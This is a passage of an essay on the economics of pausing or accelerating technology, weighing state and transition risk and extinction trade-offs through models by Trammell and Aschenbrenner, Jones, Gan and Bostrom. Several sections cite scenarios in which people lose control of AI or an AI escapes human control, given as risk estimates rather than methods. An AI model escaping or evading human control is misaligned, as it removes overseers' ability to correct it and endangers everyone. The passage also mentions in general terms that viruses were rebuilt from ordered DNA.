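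Isaias was the Atlantic's only hurricane of the year, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), so most of the season's evidence comes from the Pacific. DeepMind's model also had a smaller advantage in 2025, when the National Hurricane Center found that its own official forecasts beat most models and that DeepMind's was slightly better at short range. The model's predicted track can also change direction between forecasts six hours apart, which makes it harder for people to decide whether to evacuate an island. When Hurricane Lowell was near Hawaii in September, the model had the lowest average error, but James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecasters had found the right track sooner and more steadily.

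*The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (Molina and Rudik, 2024) examined every hurricane that struck the United States between 2005 and 2022 and found that forecast improvements since 2007 had cut total costs by 19 per cent, or about $2 billion per hurricane. Those improvements came before DeepMind's model, and nobody has yet published a similar estimate for the extra day.

The loss from a halt would depend on how broad it was. If governments had banned only AI forecasting in 2024, conventional methods might have reached the same accuracy around 2035, assuming they kept improving at the old rate. A freeze on all invention would have prevented them from ever reaching it. A limit on the largest AI training runs would probably have made no difference, because WeatherNext is a specialised model, far smaller than the systems such a limit targets. AI forecasting also depends on the older science.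 In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Dan Brown of the hurricane center said that physics-based models had provided the baseline for training the AI models.

### When the worst case is unknown

The people who bear these losses seldom have much say in the decision. A child in India who goes blind has no influence over a biosafety committee, and an old woman in a cold flat in Sapporo is unlikely to connect her electricity bill with a reactor five hundred kilometres away. Officials know that voters will blame them for an accident they allowed, but rarely for delaying a cure. Suleyman is right that caution can kill people, but boldness can too, and anyone killed by an engineered virus would have had no say in its development either.

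The nuclear and Golden Rice studies are persuasive partly because the dangers of using those technologies were small or fairly well known. To offset 1,100 deaths from pollution a year, Germany's phase-out would have to prevent an accident that killed 10,000 people about once every nine years. The country had run reactors for half a century without such an accident, so the phase-out looks like a mistake. Reviewers had also found no sign that genetically modified crops harmed people's health.

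The same arithmetic gives a very different answer if the worst case is the death of everyone. A halt that caused 1,100 deaths a year would break even if it removed a one-in-seven-million yearly chance of killing eight billion people. For a halt that caused 200,000 deaths a year, the threshold would be one in 40,000. Nobody can measure risks that small, and many researchers think the true risk from advanced AI is far larger. Counting the losses from caution therefore can't settle whether to halt such a technology, but it does show how much risk a halt would have to remove to break even.

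That reasoning can be abused, because anyone can imagine a way for almost any invention to end the world. Wesseler and Zilberman mention a reply by the philosopher Henk van den Belt, who compares extreme precaution with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should worship God because the possible reward is infinite. The wager ignores the possibility that another god, such as Odin, exists and would punish them for it. In the same way, a ban adopted to avoid one imaginary catastrophe might cause another, for example by preventing the invention that would have stopped a plague. A worst case should count only if there is some evidence for it. There is plenty for engineered pandemics, since natural smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. The evidence for AI is newer and much more disputed.

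Wesseler and Zilberman's model can help identify when a pause is justified, although they wrote it to criticise delay. Waiting is worth more if the answer will come soon. If officials had expected to learn whether Golden Rice was harmful in two years on average instead of ten, the feared harm needed to justify waiting would have fallen from about $1.7 billion to $1.46 billion. This threshold would also fall if the benefits of going ahead were smaller. A short pause in a technology whose harm might be irreversible is therefore easier to defend than a long one, provided that somebody uses the time to find out whether the technology is harmful.

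Some technologies used to respond to emergencies can also cause them. In 2020 Moderna's scientists could design a Covid-19 vaccine from the virus's published genome without waiting for a sample. Early that year, researchers at the University of Bern used the published genome to order the virus's genetic material in pieces from a supplier of synthetic DNA, and they had a living copy of the virus within a week of receiving them. They wanted it for research on treatments and tests, but someone with the same skills who wanted to do harm could follow the same steps with a deadlier virus. A government considering a ban on DNA synthesis should weigh the vaccines that doctors would lack in a natural pandemic against the deaths from any pandemic that the ban would prevent.

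## Risks that continue during a standstill

A ban on DNA synthesizers might prevent an engineered pandemic, but thousands of nuclear warheads would still exist, and laboratories would still hold dangerous viruses. Anyone who wants to halt technology for safety has to account for the dangers that would continue during the halt.

The danger of a long standstill comes almost entirely from things people have made. *Existential Risk and Growth*, by the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), cites an estimate that all natural events together have less than a one in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year, or roughly 0.1 per cent over a thousand years. Asteroids are therefore a weak reason to hurry, though Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once described the alternatives as making advanced AI go well or waiting "for the asteroid to hit" (quoted in *Muddling along is more likely than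 dystopia*).

### State risk and transition risk

State risk builds up over time, while transition risk comes from moving from one level of technology to the next. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Bostrom called the second kind "step risk", and Toby Ord later renamed it "transition risk".

Nuclear arsenals are a state risk, because a false alarm or a border war could lead to their use in any year. The first nuclear test, in July 1945, posed a transition risk. Manhattan Project physicists had calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. If they had been wrong, the disaster would have happened at the moment of the test. Postponing the test by a year would have made it safer only if somebody had used the time to check the calculation.

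Many technologies carry both kinds of risk. *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), by the Australian minister and economist Andrew Leigh, describes how researchers built the horsepox virus, a close relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments they had ordered. The work took six months and cost about $100,000. The chance of an accident in their laboratory was a transition risk. Once other people knew that the method worked, somebody could try it with smallpox in any later year, which is a state risk. Halting research the next day would have prevented further experiments of this kind, but people would still have known that the method worked.

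According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thought the ongoing risks of a world without advanced AI ("state risks") were low compared with the risk of creating it. If so, there is no great hurry to build it. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner have made the main opposing case.

### Why moving faster can reduce the total risk

Suppose the hazard rate h, the chance of catastrophe per year, depends only on the level of technology, A. In crossing a small stretch of technology, the world spends a time equal to the length of the stretch divided by its speed, dA/dt. Multiplying that time by the hazard rate and adding up all the stretches gives the cumulative hazard:

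H = ∫ h(A) / (dA/dt) dA

The probability of surviving is e^(−H). Speed is in the denominator, so a civilisation that passes through every level faster accumulates less hazard.

For example, if the world spends fifty years at levels of technology where the risk of catastrophe is 0.2 per cent a year, the total chance of catastrophe is about 9.5 per cent. At twice the speed, it spends twenty-five years there, and the chance is about 4.9 per cent. Although acceleration nearly halves the risk in this example, people living through it would meet the dangerous technology sooner and might well think that speeding up had been a mistake.

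The argument works only if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero. If it never does, catastrophe is certain at any speed. If it falls too slowly for the cumulative hazard to be finite, catastrophe remains certain despite a temporary burst of speed, but a permanent acceleration can make the total finite and survival possible. In a permanent standstill, the hazard rate stays above zero forever, so catastrophe is certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The risk in any one year might be lower than today's, but people would have to relive the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century. If the world were sent back again and again, one of those standoffs would eventually end in war.

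### Why richer societies might make themselves safer

The integral alone doesn't imply that the risk will fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect it to fall because they consider safety a luxury. As people get richer, an extra holiday matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so they become willing to give up more consumption to stay alive. Economists have given a similar explanation for pollution, which in some countries rose with industrial growth and then fell once people were rich enough to care about clean air. They call this kind of rise and fall a Kuznets curve.

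In the model of December 2024, the hazard rate is

h = constant × A^α × x^β

where x is the share of possible consumption that society keeps for itself, giving up the rest for safety. In the simulation, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the risk, and halving x cuts it to a quarter. A society whose technology doubled could therefore keep its consumption where it was, put the whole gain into safety, and end up with half the risk it started with.

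In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety, discounting the future at 2 per cent a year. At first the planner gives up nothing, because people are poor and the danger is small, and the risk rises as technology advances. Later the planner gives up more and more, and the risk falls. The model starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and sets today's risk at 0.1 per cent a year. With these assumptions, the risk peaks about twenty-five years from now, and humanity has a 65 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe forever. A sudden advance today equal to ten years of technological progress would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

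The outcome depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value slowly, the planner never gives up enough consumption for safety, and catastrophe is certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume the more hopeful case, in which it loses value quickly, which fits estimates from ordinary economic decisions such as how much people work. No one knows whether the same rate describes how a whole society would trade consumption against the risk of its own extinction.

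The same premise can also support a different conclusion. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) includes the argument that if societies should put safety further ahead of growth as they get richer, safety may already deserve more weight than faster growth.

### When going faster adds danger

Speed may make no difference to transition risk. If each of ten dangerous experiments has a fixed chance of killing everyone, doing them all in one year is as dangerous as doing one a year for a decade. The only way to reduce the total risk is to forgo some of the experiments permanently.

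Experiments may be more dangerous when they happen together, perhaps because the same few safety researchers have to watch them all. Doubling the speed of experimentation would then more than double the risk per year, so going faster would increase the total transition risk. The December 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* allows for this. The safest speed may then be finite, but "as long as there is any state risk at all ..." (reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026).

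An invented case shows how the two kinds of risk pull against each other. Take a stretch of progress that would last a hundred years at the present speed, with a state risk of 0.1 per cent a year, or 10 per cent in total if one simply adds up the years. Suppose the yearly transition risk rises with the square of the speed, and would add another 40 per cent over the stretch at the present speed. If v is the speed as a multiple of today's, the cumulative hazard in per cent is

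10/v + 40v

At the present speed, the total risk is 50 per cent, of which the transition risk contributes 40. The total falls to its minimum of 40 per cent at half the present speed, returns to 50 at a quarter, and grows without limit as the speed approaches zero. If the transition risk at the present speed were only 2.5 per cent, the safest speed would be twice the present one. The safest speed is positive in both cases, but this doesn't show whether the world is now moving too fast or too slowly.

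Government policy can make speed less dangerous. In the December 2024 model, if yearly transition risk rises with speed to the power ζ and policy doesn't change, going faster increases total transition risk once ζ exceeds 1. When society is already giving up consumption for safety, the threshold is higher (5 with the simulation's values), because a single safety measure can cover many experiments, as testing sewage for new viruses does. This is less true of protective equipment, which every laboratory has to buy. The higher threshold applies only once society starts making this sacrifice, which is about twenty-five years away in the simulation.

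### How the claim changed between 2020 and 2025

Aschenbrenner wrote the first version, a 2020 paper, alone. In its model, people choose how to divide research between consumption and safety, and risk rises and then falls. He warned that "even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail the future of humanity", though he added that under some conditions nothing could prevent an eventual catastrophe. In *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, on his website, he wrote that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

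In the 2024 versions of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner and Trammell concluded that acceleration typically makes a catastrophe less likely ever to happen, barring sufficiently extreme policy failures or direct dangers from speed itself. Those versions assume that technology grows at a given rate and policy responds to it. In the December 2025 text, they treat state risk and transition risk separately and ask how fast technology should grow to minimise risk. They find that the safest rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, they say, faster growth improves both consumption and survival, so people don't have to choose between them.

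The later claim, that the safest rate is "typically positive", is easier to defend but less useful to anyone who opposes slowing down. It is a good argument against a permanent standstill. An argument against a slower pace would also have to show that the safest rate is at least as high as the present one.

### A thousand years and ten years

Suppose the world faces a risk of 0.1 per cent a year from its present technology. It could stay there forever, or it could make a transition that has a one-off 5 per cent chance of killing everyone and leaves a risk of only 0.01 per cent a year afterwards. It could also pause for ten years and then make the transition. The cumulative risks would be:

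| Course | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent standstill | 4.9% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Transition now | 5.5% | 5.9% | 14% |
| Ten-year pause, then the same transition | 6.3% | 6.8% | 15% |
| Ten-year pause, then a transition with a 3% risk | 4.3% | 4.8% | 13% |

A thousand-year standstill is by far the most dangerous course, but a ten-year pause adds only about one percentage point of risk. If people use those ten years to reduce the risk of the transition from 5 per cent to about 4.1 per cent, the pause leaves the total risk unchanged. Reducing the transition risk further, to 3 per cent, would make the total risk lower than it would have been without the pause.

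Longer pauses have to achieve more. A pause that halved the risk of the transition would be justified for up to about 29 years. One that made the transition perfectly safe would be justified for up to 57 years, the limit for any pause. Over periods longer than 57 years, an immediate transition is safer than a permanent standstill. Someone who cared only about the next fifty years would therefore choose the standstill, which may surprise people who associate caution with concern for distant generations. In slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner likewise note that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology.

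In his 2PM commentary, Web Smith argues that freezing progress guarantees eventual catastrophe. In the model, this is correct if the freeze never ends. But he misses the difference between a permanent halt and a temporary one when he says of pausing that "it merely increases exposure time". A pause also delays the transition, and whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what people do in the meantime.

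Gan (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. A model already in use is a state hazard because it can do harm in any month. Training a stronger model adds a step hazard because nobody yet knows its properties. Pausing development removes the step hazard for as long as the pause lasts, but the state hazard continues.

Gan takes a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI goes from automating software engineering to beating top experts at virtually everything in eighteen months. At full speed, people have a 75 per cent chance of permanently losing control of AI. A twelve-month pause at the start adds a cumulative hazard of only 0.018, because the first models aren't very dangerous. Safety research during the pause cuts the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 40 per cent.

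These figures don't show that a pause would work. Gan chose the productivity of safety research to give a risk of 40 per cent, the forecasters' estimate for a world with strict safety rules. If the research were half as productive and the risk at full speed were still 75 per cent, the same calculation would give about 57 per cent. If the research achieved nothing, the pause would leave the risk slightly above 75 per cent.

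The best time for a pause is also uncertain. Safety researchers may learn more from an advanced system than from its weaker predecessors, but a more advanced system is more dangerous to keep. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the interests of people now alive and often finds it best to move quickly to human-level AI, then pause briefly before deploying it fully. The abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Bostrom says in an accompanying note that he left for future work the question of what timing would minimise existential risk.

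Even a thousand-year standstill can be safer than a transition that is risky enough. In the worked example, the standstill is safer if the transition has more than a 59 per cent chance of killing everyone. The AI Futures Project's 75 per cent is above that threshold, but it concerns loss of control, which might not kill everyone. A comment in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* makes the same point without numbers: if risk is low now and would peak at a very high level, stagnation might be better than passing through the peak.

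### Would the risk stay constant?

The 63 per cent figure assumes a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, which nobody has measured. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose that rate to match the one the economist Nicholas Stern used in his review of climate change. If the true rate were 0.01 per cent, a thousand-year standstill would carry a total risk of about 9.5 per cent, and accepting the 5 per cent risk of the transition would gain nothing.

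The risk could also change while technology stood still. Governments don't need new inventions to dismantle warheads, and they could use a long standstill to negotiate. If they halved the yearly risk every century, starting from 0.1 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would be about 13 per cent over all future time, roughly the same as the risk of the transition over a thousand years. The claim that a standstill makes catastrophe certain therefore holds only if politics never improves enough to make up for the lack of new technology.

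But politics can also get worse. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* warns against assuming that society will stay as it is if its technology does. More people could learn to use existing methods for making viruses, and a country growing poorer might be quicker to fight over what was left. The yearly risk could rise or fall during a standstill, and it becomes harder to predict the longer the standstill lasts. This uncertainty matters much less over ten years. Even if the risk doubled to 0.2 per cent a year as soon as a pause began, the total risk over the decade would be about 2 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

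### Thorstad's doubts about a safer future

Carl Sagan, Derek Parfit and Toby Ord have described the present as a "time of perils", a dangerous period that humanity will leave behind if it survives. The philosopher David Thorstad is sceptical. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that, contrary to what most people expect, reducing existential risk is usually less valuable if that risk is high.

Suppose humanity had a 20 per cent chance of dying out in every future century, including this one. On average, it would survive four more complete centuries. Removing all the danger from this century would raise the average to five, a worthwhile gain but not an astronomical one. Saving humanity now secures an immensely long future only if later centuries are much safer than this one, and Thorstad thinks people have given few good reasons to expect that.

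According to a *Summary* of his paper, he considers the Kuznets curve the best of those reasons but still rejects it. Aschenbrenner's 2020 model made risk depend on consumption, but the most worrying risks probably come from technological growth. A society that halved its consumption would keep its technical knowledge, including how to synthesize horsepox.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that the time of perils hypothesis has been defended surprisingly little for such an important claim. They believe their later model withstands Thorstad's criticism. In that model, better technology always raises the risk unless society spends more on safety, so consumption is no longer the source of the danger.

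This answers part of his objection, but the later model still assumes that society can always make itself safer by spending everything it gains from new technology on protection. If safety costs more than that, catastrophe is certain unless consumption falls to zero. The assumption is plausible for pandemics, since money can buy masks, vaccine factories and early detection of viruses. It is much harder to say what money would buy once an AI had escaped human control.

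Trammell and Aschenbrenner also reply that if the future never becomes safe, a catastrophe will happen eventually at any speed, so slowing down cannot prevent it. This is true, but it matters a good deal whether it happens in a hundred years or a thousand. A world with a risk of 0.1 per cent a year lasts a thousand years on average, and one with a risk of 1 per cent lasts a hundred. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy when risk never falls far enough. So if Thorstad is right about the future, a standstill at a low level of risk might give humanity many more centuries than progress would.

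In a model from Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), faster growth raises the hazard rate if advanced AI runs the economy and does nothing to reduce existential risks. The rate rises slowly, with the logarithm of consumption, but it never starts to fall. Whether a model favours faster growth thus depends largely on whether its designers assume that people or machines will respond to danger by reducing it.

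### Uneven progress and bad policy

The integral also assumes that everything affecting the risk speeds up together. In practice, AI that can design viruses might arrive ten years early without vaccine factories or competent inspectors arriving any sooner.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a mathematical example in which speeding up technology makes catastrophe certain. Protection improves with time, however fast technology advances, and divides the yearly risk by (1 + t)² after t years. If dangerous technology grows in proportion to the square root of (1 + t), the yearly risk falls quickly enough for its total over all future years to be finite, and humanity may survive. If the technology instead grows in proportion to (1 + t) to the power 1.5, the total is infinite and humanity is certain not to survive. They accept that speeding up vaccines while discouraging the technologies for engineering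 viruses could reduce the danger of pandemics more than speeding or slowing all research.

Leigh thinks markets push innovation in a dangerous direction. A company that builds a more capable AI model can sell it, but much of the benefit of a better safeguard goes to rivals and to people not yet born. Governments don't correct this well either. Each country would like others to pay for safer laboratories, and a minister who prevents a disaster has nothing to show voters. Governments had seen the danger of new diseases from SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika, yet many rich countries still lacked enough protective equipment and testing capacity when COVID-19 arrived.

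Competition can also keep countries from becoming more cautious as they grow richer. In a discussion of the first draft of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter points out that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they become. Companies may behave similarly. In the model from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, once the market is large enough, firms race to build human-level AI even though they expect to be worse off if they achieve it.

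Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their planner only needs to weigh consumption against safety sensibly at an ordinary discount rate, without being especially wise or caring much about distant generations. They argue that slower progress would reduce the total risk only if a policy failure were "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefits of getting richer sooner. They also say that their results are no argument against regulating dangerous technologies, since growth reduces risk in their model partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

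Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that real policy may be far from the best possible, citing work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that finds governments do too little about existential risk even by conventional standards. Even a brief policy failure could be catastrophic if the dangerous period is short. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, society takes another 25 years to become rich enough to act. In Gan's scenario, developing AI that outperforms top experts takes eighteen months at full speed, and three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. Voters would have no time to grow richer and more cautious, and any new safety research a government wanted to use would have to be ready already.

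## Weighing the gains from progress against the risk of extinction

Even if faster progress raises the chance of extinction, because dangerous technology arrives before people are rich or careful enough to control it, progress might still be worth the risk. People accept a small chance of death for a car journey or a skiing holiday, and Suleyman could argue that the benefits of new technology also justify some danger. Economists can roughly estimate this trade-off by comparing how much people value being richer with how much they value being alive.

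### A gamble on fifty times the income

Extra consumption matters less to people as they get richer. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, where utility measures how well off someone is and marginal utility is what one more unit of consumption adds to it. The usual formula for marginal utility is c^(−θ), where c is consumption and θ (theta) determines how quickly marginal utility falls as consumption rises. If consumption doubles, another dollar is worth half as much as before when θ is 1, a quarter as much when θ is 2, and an eighth as much when θ is 3. Most estimates based on people's ordinary decisions put θ above 1.

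Weighing consumption against survival also requires a value for being alive. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) starts from the value Americans typically place on preventing the death of a 40-year-old, about $10 million. Spread over the forty years that person might still live, this comes to about $250,000 a year, or about six times the average American's annual consumption of about $40,000.

Now imagine a technology that multiplies everyone's consumption by 50 with probability 1 − p and kills everyone with probability p. Count death as zero, and set present consumption and its marginal utility to 1, so that staying alive at present living standards is worth 6. If the extra consumption adds G to utility, the gamble is worth taking when

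(1 − p) × (6 + G) > 6, or p < G / (6 + G)

G = ln 50 if θ = 1

G = (1 − 50^(1−θ)) / (θ − 1) if θ > 1

With θ = 1 (logarithmic utility), G is 3.91, and the gamble is worth taking if the risk is no more than about 39 per cent. With θ = 2, G is 0.98 and the limit falls to about 14 per cent. With θ = 3, the limit is about 8 per cent.

A larger gain in consumption would hardly change the last two figures. At θ = 2, extra consumption loses value so quickly that even an infinite amount adds no more than 1 to utility. Taking the gamble therefore means risking 6 units of utility to gain at most 1, which is a bad bet if the chance of extinction is above one in seven. When θ is above 1, G can never exceed 1/(θ − 1), so the acceptable risk can never exceed 1/(1 + 6(θ − 1)), which is 14.3 per cent for θ = 2 and 7.7 per cent for θ = 3. At θ = 1 there is no such cap, but the acceptable risk rises slowly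 as consumption grows. Someone would need about 400 times as much consumption to accept an even chance of extinction.

A high θ makes people more cautious about gambling for gains but also keener to avoid losses. Suppose that refusing the technology would cut consumption by 28 per cent, as in the earlier example of slow decline, and accepting it would only keep consumption at its current level. The acceptable risk is then 5.5 per cent at θ = 1 and 7.7 per cent at θ = 3. At θ = 3, avoiding the decline justifies as much risk as a promise of unlimited wealth. The calculation treats the loss as immediate, so it exaggerates the harm of a decline spread over fifty years. Still, Suleyman's warning about falling living standards is a better reason to take risks than the hope of abundance.

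Poorer people have more to gain. At θ = 2, someone with half the average American's consumption should accept a risk of up to 29 per cent for unlimited consumption, while someone with twice the average should accept only 7 per cent. By this reasoning, the heads of AI companies, who are rich, should accept very little risk. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, however, Growiec and Prettner expect a few politicians and chief executives to make the decision for everyone, and think these people's careers suggest an unusually low aversion to this kind of risk.

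### When the prize is a longer life

In Jones's simplest model, a society can use an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent each year it runs, with a 1 per cent yearly chance of extinction. A year of life is at first worth six times a year's consumption, so the risk is as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the gain. People value their lives more as they get richer, and they should switch the AI off once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. If θ = 1, that takes forty years, by which time they are 55 times as rich and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If θ = 2, it takes four and a half years, by which time they are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, they should never switch the AI on.

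Jones then considers a single decision to adopt AI, with a risk of extinction that people face only once. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. These are the largest risks worth taking:

| θ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
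| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At θ = 2, the limit for infinite consumption is half the 14.3 per cent in the earlier gamble. It is lower because people in Jones's model keep getting richer without AI, so they give up less by refusing it.

When θ is 2 or 3, halving the death rate makes far more difference than any amount of money. Jones writes that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", so the benefit doesn't shrink as people get richer. The model discounts the future by 2 per cent a year, half of it for mortality, which makes the whole future worth 50 years of present life. Halving mortality lowers the discount to 1.5 per cent and raises the future's worth to 67 years. That improvement would justify a 25 per cent risk of extinction, even if nobody became any richer.

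This is the strongest economic case for continuing to develop AI, but it depends on AI doubling life expectancy, from 100 to 200 years in the model. It also assumes that the medical gains and the danger come from the same system. If specialised AI could find most of the cures, people would have much less reason to risk their lives on a more dangerous kind.

Jones acknowledges leaving out work that would make AI safer. Including it might make waiting the best choice. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended the model to cover pauses, and in August 2025 reported an error in the code behind those results. With the corrected code, a pause is the best choice in some of the cases. Jones's planner also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people would consider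 the first much worse, since nobody would be left to rebuild or have children. If they are right, all the limits in the table are too high.

### A stricter answer, and where it comes from

Growiec and Prettner find that a planner acting for everyone should accept almost no risk of extinction. They suppose that AI takes over the running of the economy and raises growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year. If θ is 1.5 and the discount rate is 3 per cent, the planner should accept at most a 0.28 per cent chance of immediate extinction. The limit falls to about one in 87,000 at θ = 2 but rises to 45 per cent at θ = 1.

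Much of this caution comes from how Growiec and Prettner value life. They set utility to zero at subsistence, the least consumption a person can survive on, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that amount. Nobody could live on a 47,000th of an average income. Setting utility to zero at such a low level makes a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption at θ = 1.5, compared with 6 in Jones's model. Using Jones's value of life with all their other assumptions raises the limit from 0.28 per cent to about 16 per cent. A planner should therefore still refuse large risks when θ is above 1, but the case for refusing nearly all risk is much weaker than it looks.

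Their estimate of how much people should pay for safety holds up better. Even at θ = 1, they find that people in the fast-growing economy should permanently give up 87.5 per cent of their annual consumption to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, the figure is still about 80 per cent. Such a large sacrifice can make sense because, at 30 per cent growth, consumption increases eightfold in about seven years, so giving up seven-eighths of it means reaching each level of wealth about seven years later. The faster people expect AI to make them rich, the less they lose by waiting a few years for it to become safer.

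### Faster science and engineered viruses

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Matt Clancy (2024), a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asks a similar question about science in general. He estimates that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year. He weighs this against the danger that better biology will let more people engineer deadly viruses. He leaves out the dangers of AI, partly because companies now drive its progress and he focuses on academic research that governments and charities fund.

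Clancy finds that if engineered viruses couldn't end civilisation, faster science would be worthwhile unless the new dangers killed an extra 0.15 per cent of the population every year, or about 12 million people at present. He takes his estimates of the danger from a forecasting tournament with 170 participants, roughly half of them subject experts and half superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions). After long discussions, the median expert gave a 10.25 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within some five-year period by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave a 4 per cent chance.

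Even the experts' figure is small compared with the benefits of science. A 10 per cent chance of losing 1 per cent of the population, spread over the rest of the century, is an expected loss of a little over 0.001 per cent of the population a year. An engineered pandemic could kill far more than 1 per cent, but it would have to be about a hundred times as deadly as that to reach Clancy's threshold.

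The answer changes once extinction is possible. Clancy calculates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' forecasts. In one version of his model, using the experts' figures, faster science is a mistake if humanity's long-run future is worth more than a hundred years of present welfare. Using the superforecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth vastly more for faster science to be a mistake. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but their track record is on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody can have a track record of predicting extinction.

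The value placed on the long-run future thus matters as much as the size of the risk, and economists' discount rates tend to make that value very small. At a rate of 3 per cent, people living 196 years from now count for about 0.3 per cent as much as people living today. The planner in Growiec and Prettner's model would therefore accept an AI certain to kill everyone, provided it did so more than 196 years from now.

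### Counting everyone who might ever live

Many philosophers reject this kind of discounting, because a person's suffering seems no less important if it happens later. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) works out what follows if future lives count as much as present ones. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10 trillion stars and that some 10 billion people could live around each. On these figures, more than 10 trillion possible lives are lost for every second of delay in settling those stars.

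Bostrom concludes that this argument favors safety over speed, although it looks like an overwhelming case for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a century's delay would lose only a tiny fraction of those lives, whereas extinction would lose them all. He calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, so a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by only one part in a billion. Anyone who accepts this should put safety first whenever it conflicts with speed.

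The argument works only if a happy life that never begins counts as a loss, even though nobody exists to miss it. On a "person-affecting" view, which counts only what happens to people who exist or will exist anyway, extinction is bad for those it kills but not for the trillions who are never born. In the same essay, Bostrom wrote that on this view, if present people had no hope of living much longer than usual, extinction would take about forty years of life from each of them, a disaster comparable to world poverty or disease. But if advanced technology might let them live for an extremely long time, they would want it to arrive before they died, so they would have to balance speed against safety.

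### Counting the people alive now

In 2026 Bostrom returned to the person-affecting view and built models of it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Refusing the operation isn't safe either, since about 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only options are to launch superintelligence now or never, launching increases average life expectancy when

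(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk of extinction below about 97 per cent.

That figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent. The calculation also assumes that people want to maximise their average lifespan whatever the risk. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin to double their remaining years or die immediately. In some versions he allows for this by giving extra years a diminishing value, with a parameter like θ set to 0.26. But at that setting, someone would still accept a 40 per cent chance of immediate death to double a fixed remaining lifespan, and many people would surely refuse.

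People could also launch superintelligence later, after more safety research. In the basic model, an average person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in each year of waiting. If the risk from AI is 20 per cent and research cuts it by a tenth every year, the first year of research lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. But waiting that year also lowers an average person's chance of benefiting by about 2 points, because the 2.5 per cent who die miss out only in the 80 per cent of cases where the launch would have succeeded. Waiting therefore soon stops being worthwhile, and the best delay is eight months.

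For someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival, the deaths of individuals during a delay don't affect when to launch AI, and the risk of waiting is that something else destroys humanity first. The table below is based on a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the rate Trammell and Aschenbrenner use for the present, and on the assumption that a successful launch would end that risk. The initial risk from AI is 20 per cent in every case. The middle column gives Bostrom's results, and the last column repeats the calculation for long-term survival.

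| Yearly reduction in AI risk | Best delay for people alive now | Best delay for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | None |
| 1% | None | 79 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 7 years |

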